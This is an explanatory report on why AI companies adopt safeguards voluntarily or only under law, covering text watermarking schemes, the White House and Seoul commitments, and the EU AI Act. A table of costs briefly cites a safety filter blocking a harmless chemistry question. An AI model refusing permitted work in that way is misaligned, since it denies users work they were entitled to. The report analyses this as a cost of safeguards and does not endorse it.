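# Which safety measures AI companies ship voluntarily and which wait for a mandate

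## What counts as shipping a safeguard voluntarily, and what it costs

AI companies add safeguards to their products to limit the harm they can do. Filters stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, image generators sign their files so other software can trace a picture to its source, and some services estimate a user's age before allowing certain conversations. Companies shipped many of these measures before any law required them, but they built or promised others and then held them back until a law set a date.

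Anyone drafting a law on AI has to judge, for each safety measure, whether companies will adopt it without being required to. Without a rule, the public relies on measures that companies may never ship, or may ship and later withdraw. But Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warn in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that poorly designed regulation can discourage innovation and even increase risks to the public.

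A *safeguard* is any measure a company adds to an AI model or product to reduce harm from its use or failure. *Voluntary adoption* means putting a safeguard into the product when no law in force requires it. A *mandate* is a legal duty with a penalty, and the penalty distinguishes it from a promise. Without a penalty, companies may decline to take part, claim to take part but do nothing, do only part of what they promised, or do it in a way that no outsider can verify, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

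A safeguard has shipped "into the product" only when it is *on by default*, meaning it is active for every user covered unless someone switches it off. An announcement, a pilot or an opt-in setting doesn't qualify. A *watermark* is a machine-detectable pattern placed in the generated text, image, audio or video itself, and the status of OpenAI's text watermark of October 2026 depended on the user. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), eligible users of ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex in the EU would get it on every plan. Business customers who reach the models through OpenAI's programming interface could switch it on anywhere in the world, but it was off by default. Nothing changed for ChatGPT users outside the EU. The statement "OpenAI adopted text watermarking" would therefore be accurate only for the eligible EU users.

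### From own initiative to a law in force

Companies ship most safeguards under some degree of pressure, between pure goodwill and a direct legal order. The steps in this range are easier to follow in order of increasing pressure.

A company ships a safeguard on its *own initiative* when nobody outside the company has asked for it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, while its separate Frontier Governance Framework covers specific duties in California and the EU.

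A company that backs out of a *public pledge* risks its reputation but faces no other penalty. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised in 2023 to add stricter safeguards once its models crossed certain capability levels. It followed through in May 2025 by switching on safeguards it calls ASL-3, which include filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. But a company can also rewrite its own pledge. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the 2026 version turned some of the earlier unilateral commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Wang and colleagues scored 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments and found an average of 53%, but public information often left it unclear whether a company had done anything it would not have done without signing.

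A customer requirement that looks like market demand can come indirectly from the law. OpenAI tells business customers that its output carries signals of origin that they can pass along to help meet their own obligations. Anthropic gives access to its watermark detector to selected enterprises that need to check their own output for legal reasons.

A lawsuit puts more pressure on a company, because a court can award damages even where no statute names the safeguard. But Askell and colleagues point out that some harms, such as reduced trust in online sources, are so diffuse that it may be difficult to hold any one company liable for them.

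It can be hard to tell whether a company made a pledge voluntarily or under threat of regulation. When the White House announced its voluntary commitments, it also said it would "take decisive action to keep Americans safe". The companies expected regulation when they signed, and agreed to keep the commitments until it arrived on the same issues.

The last two steps are a *law passed but not yet in force* and a *law in force*. A safeguard can go through every step without changing much. Several companies already published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk when California took up SB 53, a bill that requires large developers to publish such frameworks and fines those that break them. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". Publishing a framework was voluntary in 2023 but is now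 required of large developers in California, so any statement that a safeguard is voluntary needs to specify when and where.

### Adoption just before a deadline

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026. A company that switched on a watermark in July 2026 strictly meets the definition of voluntary adoption, but this is weak evidence that it would have done so without the law.

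One reason is that a company that means to comply on the day has to build and test beforehand. The EU also rewarded companies that moved early. It offered a *code of practice*, a document that companies may sign to show how they will meet a legal duty. Signing is voluntary, but the duty, in this case Article 50, applies whether or not they sign. The European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* invited companies to join before 2 August and told them that enforcement would then focus on whether they followed the code. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate, and national authorities will assess each case separately. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission.

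A safeguard shipped after a law takes effect can be just as hard to classify. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, generative systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. OpenAI announced its text watermark on 5 October, before the deadline for its older systems. But OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes the watermark as a response to the EU AI Act, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the same reason for Claude's.

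When a legal deadline moves, a company's response is better evidence of why it adopted a safeguard than its own explanation. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes an amending law that postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 but kept the general date for transparency duties. If a company had a safeguard ready for the old date and shelved it on hearing of the delay, it had been acting because of the law. Keeping the safeguard running would be some evidence of another motive, though weaker evidence, since the duty is still coming.

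### A mark that nobody sees and a cost that people notice

Whether users can see a safeguard is a separate matter from whether they notice what it costs them, so we can't assume that companies will willingly ship a safeguard just because it is invisible. A *noticed cost* is a loss that users perceive, such as a refused request, an ID check or the risk that someone will identify them as an AI user. An *unseen safeguard* is one that ordinary users do not perceive in normal use, whatever it costs the company.

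The safeguards that users notice are often the ones that burden them. Users notice an ID check and are burdened by it, but they neither see nor lose anything when a chatbot provider hardens its servers against theft of the model. Text watermarks are an exception. Anthropic says that readers cannot distinguish marked text from unmarked text, but Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) relays a Business Insider report that dozens of people had posted on X about cancelling their Claude subscriptions over the mark, including one on a plan that starts at $100 a month.

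Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* describes users who worried that others would use a detector to find the watermark and assume that AI had done all the work. OpenAI raised a related concern in 2024, warning that a text watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers' use of AI as a writing aid, The Independent reported. This drawback comes from what other people may conclude, so making the watermark harder to see does not reduce it.

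The cancellations show that a company can lose customers over an imperceptible mark, but it's unclear how many. Business Insider spoke to four people who had cancelled, and angry customers post more than contented ones, so online complaints are a poor guide to the total. Anthropic said it had seen no broader trend. It has the figures, but it also has a reason to play the matter down.

In the same week of August 2026, Google said it would let users remove the visible watermark from images, videos and music made with several of its models, according to a Forbes report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Criticized For Adding Watermarks to Text that Claude Generates* (2026).

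### Who pays, and in what form

Askell and colleagues list the ways in which care costs a company money. It has to pay for data, testing and research. It may lose the advantage of being first to market. Its product may perform worse, as a self-driving car does under a speed limit, and it may forgo a lucrative product altogether. Applied to safeguards in current AI products, the costs look like this:

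| Type of cost | Who bears it first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost users | The company | A subscriber cancels over a watermark |
| Refused work | The user | A filter blocks a harmless chemistry question |
| Delay | The company and its waiting customers | A release waits for another round of tests |
| Computing | The company | A second model reads every prompt and answer |
| Staff | The company | Specialists review flagged accounts |
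| Postponed revenue | The company | A finished model stays off general sale |

The middle column omits two groups because safeguards affect them indirectly. One is rivals' customers, who can face the same friction as the first company's users when their own provider copies a safeguard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, commits the company to a significant effort to match any competitor's markedly better protection against catastrophic risk if it could do so at similar or lower cost.

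A safeguard's mistakes can harm third parties. OpenAI reports its watermark detection rates at a target *false positive rate* of 1%, meaning the detector is set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked items. If a university ran 2,000 honestly written essays through a detector at that setting, it should expect about 20 false alarms.

Third parties also bear much of the harm when a safeguard is absent, so the company's interest differs from the public's. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition. A developer might prefer a system that nobody can misuse, but if the victims are strangers who cannot sue and no regulation prevents the misuse, building the protection may cost more than it brings in.

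### When a company will ship alone

Their argument can be condensed into one inequality. A company that cares only about profit ships a safeguard on its own if

B + P > C + R

*B* is the private benefit from customers who prefer a safer product, a better reputation and staff who stay. *P* is the expected penalties avoided, which is the chance of a fine or damages award multiplied by its size. *C* is the direct cost in computing, staff and delay. *R* is the profit lost to rivals that do not ship the safeguard, which is roughly the number of users times the share who leave because of the safeguard times the yearly profit per user.

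The company's test doesn't count the harm a safeguard prevents to outsiders, so a safeguard can be well worth having for society and still fail the test. R weighs heavily on the company but is mostly no loss to society, because the profit moves to a competitor.

A rule that binds all rivals raises P. It also lowers R, because users annoyed by the safeguard would find the same one in competing products. Askell and colleagues use this to explain why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not compete by cutting safety. Regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the minimum standard of safety.

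Anthropic made the same case when it endorsed SB 53, arguing that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

Something like R also appears in the companies' safety policies. Anthropic says in a post explaining the new version of its policy (Anthropic, 2026) that it could implement the ASL-3 safeguards alone at reasonable cost, but that stronger ones might prove impossible without collective action. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for everyone. It also contains promises that depend on rivals. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant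 lead.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would publicly announce the adjustment. The EU's AI Office accepts such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

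These texts show that companies think about R, or at least that they like to talk about it. The texts don't establish how big R is, because a company that wants to avoid C has good reason to blame its competitors.

The inequality has other limits. Askell and colleagues treat companies as purely profit-seeking to model a worst case, though they say they do not find this plausible. People's dislike of causing harm adds to B. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. If latecomers do better, as some research on other industries suggests, R shrinks without any law.

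### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented, except for the maximum fine. A chatbot company has 10 million paying users, earns €50 profit a year on each, and has a turnover of €2 billion. It is considering a safeguard that some users will dislike.

Without a rule, the company's benefit B is €8 million a year, mostly from business customers who want the safeguard. P is €1 million, for lawsuits the company might avoid. The direct cost C is €5 million. The company expects 2% of its users, 200,000 people, to move to a rival that lacks the safeguard, so R is €10 million. B + P is €9 million and C + R is €15 million, so the company does not ship the safeguard.

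Now a law requires every provider to ship the safeguard. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On that scale, this company risks a fine of up to €60 million. If it puts the chance of such a fine at 5%, P rises by €3 million to €4 million. R falls to €2 million because only 0.4% of users now leave, either giving up chatbots or finding a tool that ignores the law. The left side is now €12 million and the right side €7 million, so the company ships the safeguard.

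Most of the change came from the law binding rivals too. The threat of a fine shifted the comparison by €3 million, while the fall in R shifted it by €8 million. If the law had bound only this company, the comparison would have been €12 million against €15 million, and a purely profit-seeking firm would have risked the fine rather than ship the safeguard. The firm also wouldn't ship it if the law failed to cover one popular rival and 1.6% of users left, because R would be €8 million and the right side would be €13 million. The fine still matters because without it the rivals might not comply either.

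Finally, suppose the safeguard prevents €30 million of harm to people outside the market. That would be enough to convince a legislator to require it, but it would not change the company's calculation.

### How to judge a real case

Nobody outside a company knows its B or its R, so an analyst has to rely on what is observable. Working in the following order avoids most of the pitfalls.

1. *Define the safeguard* narrowly enough that two people would agree on whether a product has it. "Labels AI content" is too loose. A watermark sits in the content itself, while a *content credential* is signed information about origin attached to a file under an industry standard called C2PA, and it disappears when someone strips the file's metadata. A company can truthfully claim to support "provenance" with only one of them.

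2. *Establish what shipped*: in which products, for which users, in which countries, from what date, and whether on by default. A promise to ship belongs in a separate column.

3. *Identify who notices the cost.* If users notice it, they can leave, and R may be large. If only the company's accountants notice it, C matters more than R.

4. *Look for pressure.* Put every relevant law, bill, lawsuit and customer demand on a timeline beside the launch date. The manner of the launch can help as well. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* observes that the company disclosed the change in a help-page update rather than a product announcement, and takes this as a fair signal of compliance.

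5. *Compare with other cases*, meaning the same safeguard at other companies or the same company where no law applies. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that its text watermark applies wherever it offers Claude, worldwide, whereas OpenAI confined its default to the EU. Google, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*, was already marking most of its AI-generated text. All three face the same Article 50. The law can account for the timing at Anthropic and OpenAI, but something else has to explain why one of them went further than European law asked and the other did not.

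## Checking company promises against what was shipped

A company's promise is a good starting point for establishing what it shipped, because it gives outsiders something definite to look for. Researchers have scored AI companies on eight commitments that companies made to the White House starting in July 2023, and on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024.

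To check a promise, it helps to ask six questions in this order. What exactly did the company promise? Does its release record contain the safeguard? Is the safeguard on by default? Which products, models and countries does it cover? Can outsiders test it? Has the company withdrawn it since?

### The wording of a promise

Companies agreed with the White House to develop "provenance and/or watermarking systems for audio or visual content". The commitment did not cover text, so OpenAI did not break it by withholding a text watermark it had built by 2024. Wang and colleagues gave the company full marks for watermarking.

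The commitment also excluded content that people can easily tell from reality, including the default voices of AI assistants, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any released at the time, so a company could leave its existing image generator's output unmarked without breaking the commitment.

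Vague wording has a similar effect. Companies promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, usually through a "bug bounty". A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that even a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies".

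In the United States, a company that breaks a promise runs some legal risk even if the promise has no enforcement clause. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission can treat the breach as a deceptive practice.

### From the promise to the product

The best evidence that a company shipped a safety measure is a dated document about a specific product, such as release notes or a *model card*, which describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Companies' summaries of their own compliance can be generous. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. A missing document can also be informative. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, according to Stelling, Murray and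 colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

It can be hard to tell from a score whether a safeguard is on by default. Wang and colleagues gave Adobe and Amazon the same mark for labelling images. Their evidence for Adobe was mainly a web app that lets creators attach content credentials to their work. Their evidence for Amazon was a statement that every image or video from its Nova models carries a watermark. On that evidence, only Amazon's safeguard is on by default.

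Where an indicator concerned a specific model, Wang and colleagues looked at each company's flagship. A full mark is therefore weak evidence about the company's older or cheaper models, and it doesn't establish that users in every country get the safeguard. Both need to be checked separately.

Outsiders can test some safeguards directly. Amazon offers a tool that detects its own image watermark, so they can generate a picture and run it through the detector. *Red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, is harder to check. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained to Transformer that outsiders didn't know the results of companies' red-teaming or exactly what the companies were testing for.

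### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge, and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two of the researchers separately made all 480 decisions and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers accepted only information that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, which ruled out leaks and press reports.

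OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only in July 2024. The average is 53% in the full paper and 52% in the abstract of Wang and colleagues' published conference version.

| Commitment | Average | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking audio and visual content | 92% | 84% among the eight companies with audio or visual models |
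| Public reporting | 64% | Every company reported its models' capabilities |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing with government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk in the pledge |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI |
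| Third-party reporting of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% | Eleven companies scored zero, or ten |

The last row, on securing model weights, has two sets of figures because the paper's abstract and detailed results disagree. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's controls. The abstract gives an average score of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, including Palantir. The detailed results give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies at zero. Three yes/no answers about one company moved the average by six percentage points, so small differences in average score between commitments mean little.

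The overall average also depends on the weighting. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 indicators, while third-party reporting accounts for two. If each commitment counts equally, the average drops to 49%.

### What the scores can and cannot establish

A zero means the researchers found no adequate published evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep a promise and still score zero. This matters most for safeguards that outsiders can't see. A company that guards its model weights closely but publishes nothing about it gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed. Google got no point for its cybersecurity practices around model weights, but it would be surprising if the company had no such practices.

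Wang and colleagues accept that full transparency about security could weaken it, but they note that at least one company met each of the security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. That's a good argument for asking companies to publish more, but a score of zero still doesn't show that a safeguard is missing. The 92% and 17% figures therefore don't show that companies are much better at marking images than at protecting their models.

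The method can also be too generous, because the researchers credited steps that fitted a commitment even where the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got full marks for third-party reporting on evidence up to the end of 2024, although Transformer had reported about five months earlier that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models. OpenAI may have changed the programme, or the researchers and Transformer may have applied different standards.

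Some commitments did not suit every signatory. Half of the 16 companies, including Anthropic, had no audio or visual models and so got full marks for watermarking by default. Other signatories largely don't develop models, so they may have had few weights to secure. Wang and colleagues recommend writing separate commitments for each company, or for each role in the supply chain.

The study can't establish whether the pledge changed anything, because the researchers had no scores from before July 2023 or for similar companies that never signed. Some of their results suggest other causes. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which the researchers attributed to market forces. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September, although both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect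 that the commitments fit the first group's existing business practices better. If so, the high scorers were already inclined to do what they promised.

### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

One promise in the Seoul commitments is easier to check. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below those thresholds. The thresholds were due before a follow-up summit in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields.

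How many companies kept the commitment depends on what qualifies as a framework. The number of signatories grew from 16 to 20, and twelve had published a framework by late 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight as failing to honour the commitment. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists only six companies as having published nothing. It lists IBM and Samsung separately because IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

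Two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework two years after Seoul, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). If a large developer covered by SB 53 first publishes a framework now, that is weaker evidence that the voluntary promise worked than if it had published one before the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, examined what the twelve published frameworks commit companies to. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI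 helped write G42's framework.

These percentages measure how demanding companies' promises are, so they aren't comparable with the White House scores, which measure published evidence that companies kept their promises. The researchers also calculated that a framework combining the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would score 54%. Companies had already shown that they could write much stronger commitments than most of them did. But a company can score well by publishing a detailed document that it ignores, or score badly because its document is thin even though its internal controls are good.

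The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses more than companies' written commitments. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, only one of which directly concerned the Seoul commitments. They used public information and a survey that five of the companies answered. On a scale where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic got 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while Mistral came last with 0.33. Google DeepMind scored well above Meta, which got 1.32, but Stelling and colleagues had put Meta one percentage point ahead based on the companies' written commitments.

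Even with a survey, outsiders can't check every safeguard. The institute says that it cannot assess companies' investment in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it, and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful.

### Promises that change after publication

A check can go out of date when a company rewrites its promise. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. By July, reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

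Companies don't always point out changes to their safety commitments. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks and compared each change with the company's own account of the revision. For the eight revisions that came with an account, a reader could not have identified 64% of the material changes from it. The figure falls to 30% if the account only has to mention the general type of commitment that changed. xAI published no account of its four revisions.

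Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies left 70% of the weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for instance, had set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version referred only to "historical rates", but the company's announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

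Some of these changes may have been sensible corrections, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. The study's method is also weak in that Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, no second person coded the changes independently, and Claude's developer is one of the companies under study. The models often disagreed about whether a company had fully or partly announced a change. They agreed much more on the direction of the changes, so the finding that most were weakenings is more reliable than the exact share that went unannounced.

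SB 53's fines, which can reach $1 million per violation, could make companies promise less, but Zhu's figures don't show this so far. Weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in three revisions completed before the law took effect and 72% in five completed afterwards, though eight revisions are too few for a firm conclusion.

Anyone checking a promise should save a dated copy. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file at the same address or under the same version label. In two of those cases, the changes were material. The Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, supplied 14 of the files in the study.

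### The 2026 promises

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new White House pledge on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The pledge had no deadlines until the White House published some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

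These promises are easier to check than those of 2023, since a company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by the deadline. But the companies need only "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance by the end of January, so a company that tries and fails has still kept its promise. The auditors also have no date by which they must finish, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any of its models.

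## Watermarks in AI-written text

The 2023 White House commitments on watermarking did not cover text, and EU law did not require companies to mark AI-written text until August 2026. Before then, Google began watermarking the text of its Gemini chatbot, while OpenAI had a working watermark but did not release it. Both companies faced much the same technical limits, so those limits probably don't explain why they chose differently.

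### How a watermark gets into the words

A chatbot writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a way to hide a pattern in these choices in 2022. Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, describes the scheme as the root of both Google's and Anthropic's watermarks. It works like this:

1. The model gives every possible next word a probability, *p*.
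2. Without a watermark, software picks among the words with a random number, so a word with a probability of 50% comes up half the time.
3. With a watermark, the software combines a secret key with the last few words and calculates a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate. These numbers look random, but the same key and the same preceding words always produce the same numbers.
4. The software picks the candidate with the highest value of r^(1/p), which is *r* raised to the power of 1 divided by *p*.
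5. To check a text later, a detector that has the key recalculates *r* for each word and adds up the scores, which are −ln(1 − r). The words picked in step 4 tend to have a high *r*, so marked text tends to get a high total.

The detector needs only the text and the key, not the user's prompt or the model's probabilities. The software developer Tim Bray, in *Text Watermarking* (2026), summarizes the idea as "Remember the seed". The seed is the secret number that starts a random number generator.

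Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and has three candidates for the next word. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.160 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.475 |
| wet | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.002 |

The software writes "overcast". In another sentence the preceding words would differ, so the values of *r* would too, and the software might pick "grey". The key replaces the usual random draw, but over many different sentences the software still picks each word in proportion to its probability, so "grey" comes up half the time.

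"Overcast" has an *r* of 0.80 and scores 1.61. Words written by someone without the key score 1 on average, but one in five of them would score at least 1.61 by luck. A single word therefore can't show that a text is watermarked, and the detector has to add up the scores of many words. If the model always chose between two equally likely words, its choices would score 1.5 on average. With *k* equally likely words, the average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*k*.

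The next table applies this to three imaginary passages, with the detector set to a false positive rate of 1%.

| Passage | Total needed to flag it | Average total if marked | Marked passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words, each a choice between two | 18.8 | 15 | about 14% |
| 100 words, each a choice between two | 124.7 | 150 | about 99% |
| 100 words, only 10 of them a choice between two | 124.7 | 105 | about 3% |

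Companies use variations on this scheme. Google's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic adapted for Claude, replaces step 4 with a knockout tournament. The software draws several candidate words according to their probabilities and gives each a value based on the key and the preceding words. The candidate with the higher value advances to the next round. The detector then averages the values of the words in a text.

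As a side effect, a fixed key makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike. OpenAI's method, textGrain, limits this by leaving more real randomness in the choice of words. This also weakens the watermark signal, according to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026).

### Why some text barely carries a mark

When the model has only one sensible option, the formula gives an average score of 1, the same as for unmarked text. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, the *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica" and the key can't affect the choice. The same is true of "2 + 2 =" and of much computer code, where a different word would break the program. Comments inside the code allow more choice of words.

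Proofreading by Claude leaves little trace, because only its corrections can carry the watermark. But if Claude translates a person's essay, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the watermark. A positive result therefore means that Claude probably processed the text, but it doesn't show who came up with the ideas.

In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) measured how much the type of text affects watermark detection. They ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 open-ended questions and 364 programming problems. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 39% of watermarked prose passages that were 200 tokens long and 56–59% of those that were 400 tokens long.

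The detector did little better than guessing on code. Given one watermarked and one unwatermarked program, it would score the watermarked one higher only 55–57% of the time. Between a quarter and a third of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. The researchers used a simple detector, so the companies' own detectors may do better.

The legal duty to mark output covers code as well as prose. A company might reasonably turn the watermark off where the output can vary little, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that no company discloses whether it does this, or for what share of its output.

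### OpenAI's two years of debate

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a working text watermark and had debated for about two years whether to release it. The watermark was "99.9% effective", according to internal documents cited in Search Engine Journal's summary of the report.

OpenAI also ran surveys in April 2023, according to the Journal. People worldwide supported a tool for detecting AI text by about four to one. But among ChatGPT users, 69% expected such a tool to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not.

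The last figure almost directly measures R, the profit a company loses to rivals that do not ship the safeguard. It probably overstates R, because people don't always do what they say in surveys, and using a product less doesn't necessarily mean leaving it. Still, even a small part of 30% would be a serious loss. The public's support did little to offset it, since people who want the safeguard, such as teachers trying to spot AI-written homework, aren't necessarily paying customers.

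OpenAI gave other reasons in public. It said people could get around the watermark by having another AI model reword the text, and it worried about stigma for non-native English writers. BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool that can reveal whether text has been created by AI* quotes OpenAI's warning that circumvention would be "trivial" for bad actors, and its view that metadata was more promising. But metadata is attached to a file, so text copied out of a chat window doesn't carry it.

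The point about evasion is correct, but it matters less for students and office workers who paste an answer unchanged. OpenAI's concern about stigma was for people who use AI, and who might rely on it more because English is not their first language. Even a detector that made no mistakes would expose them more often. This is separate from the research showing that ordinary AI detectors, which look for a machine-like style, wrongly flag non-native writers more often. As Nemecek and colleagues note, that finding does not directly apply to watermarks, because a watermark detector looks for a key rather than a style.

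OpenAI's actions in 2026 make it hard to believe that these reasons were decisive. Rewording still defeats its watermark, and the risk of stigma should be at least as high in the EU as in the United States, since most people in the EU are not native English speakers. Yet OpenAI turned the watermark on by default only in the EU, which matches where the law applies rather than the strength of either objection.

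The objections may still be sincere, since a company can dislike a rule for good reasons and obey it anyway. OpenAI may also have fixed problems with its 2024 prototype by the time it published textGrain in 2026. Still, both the commercial explanation and the public reasons account for the delay, but only the commercial explanation accounts for the geography.

### Why Google went ahead

Google added its SynthID-Text watermark to Gemini's consumer products in 2024, though EU law did not require it. In a test covering nearly 20 million live responses, Google gave some users watermarked text and others unmarked text, and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

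This is good evidence that the watermark did not spoil the answers, though Google ran the test itself and published only aggregate results. It is much weaker evidence about R, because a user who gives an answer a thumbs-up might still mind a teacher or client tracing it to Gemini. OpenAI had asked its users about something closer to that concern, and their responses were discouraging.

Google's published results don't establish why it shipped its watermark, but several differences from OpenAI could have made R smaller or B, the private benefit, larger.

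Few users seem to have noticed Google's watermark in Gemini's text. When people protested against Claude's watermark in August 2026, Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) remarked that Google had apparently been doing something similar already. Users also had little to fear from Google's mark, because the public had no tool for checking Gemini's text.

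Google's wider business may also have mattered. It runs the largest search engine, so it has an interest in telling AI text from human text on the web, whereas OpenAI depended much more on a single chatbot. Google was also already watermarking images with SynthID, so the text version extended an existing programme. These explanations are plausible but untested, and Google's managers may simply have liked the idea.

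OpenAI's delay might be explained by the risk of losing users to a rival without watermarks, which the survey had asked about. Google's decision weakens that explanation, because from 2024 one of OpenAI's biggest rivals had watermarks, and OpenAI still waited about two more years. However, its users could have gone to Claude or another unmarked chatbot, and many may not have known about Gemini's watermark.

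### What changed under EU law

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content and make it detectable as AI-generated. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems. Text generated before August needs no mark, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. The accompanying code of practice accepts watermarking as one suitable technique and commits signatories to providing a means of detection. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

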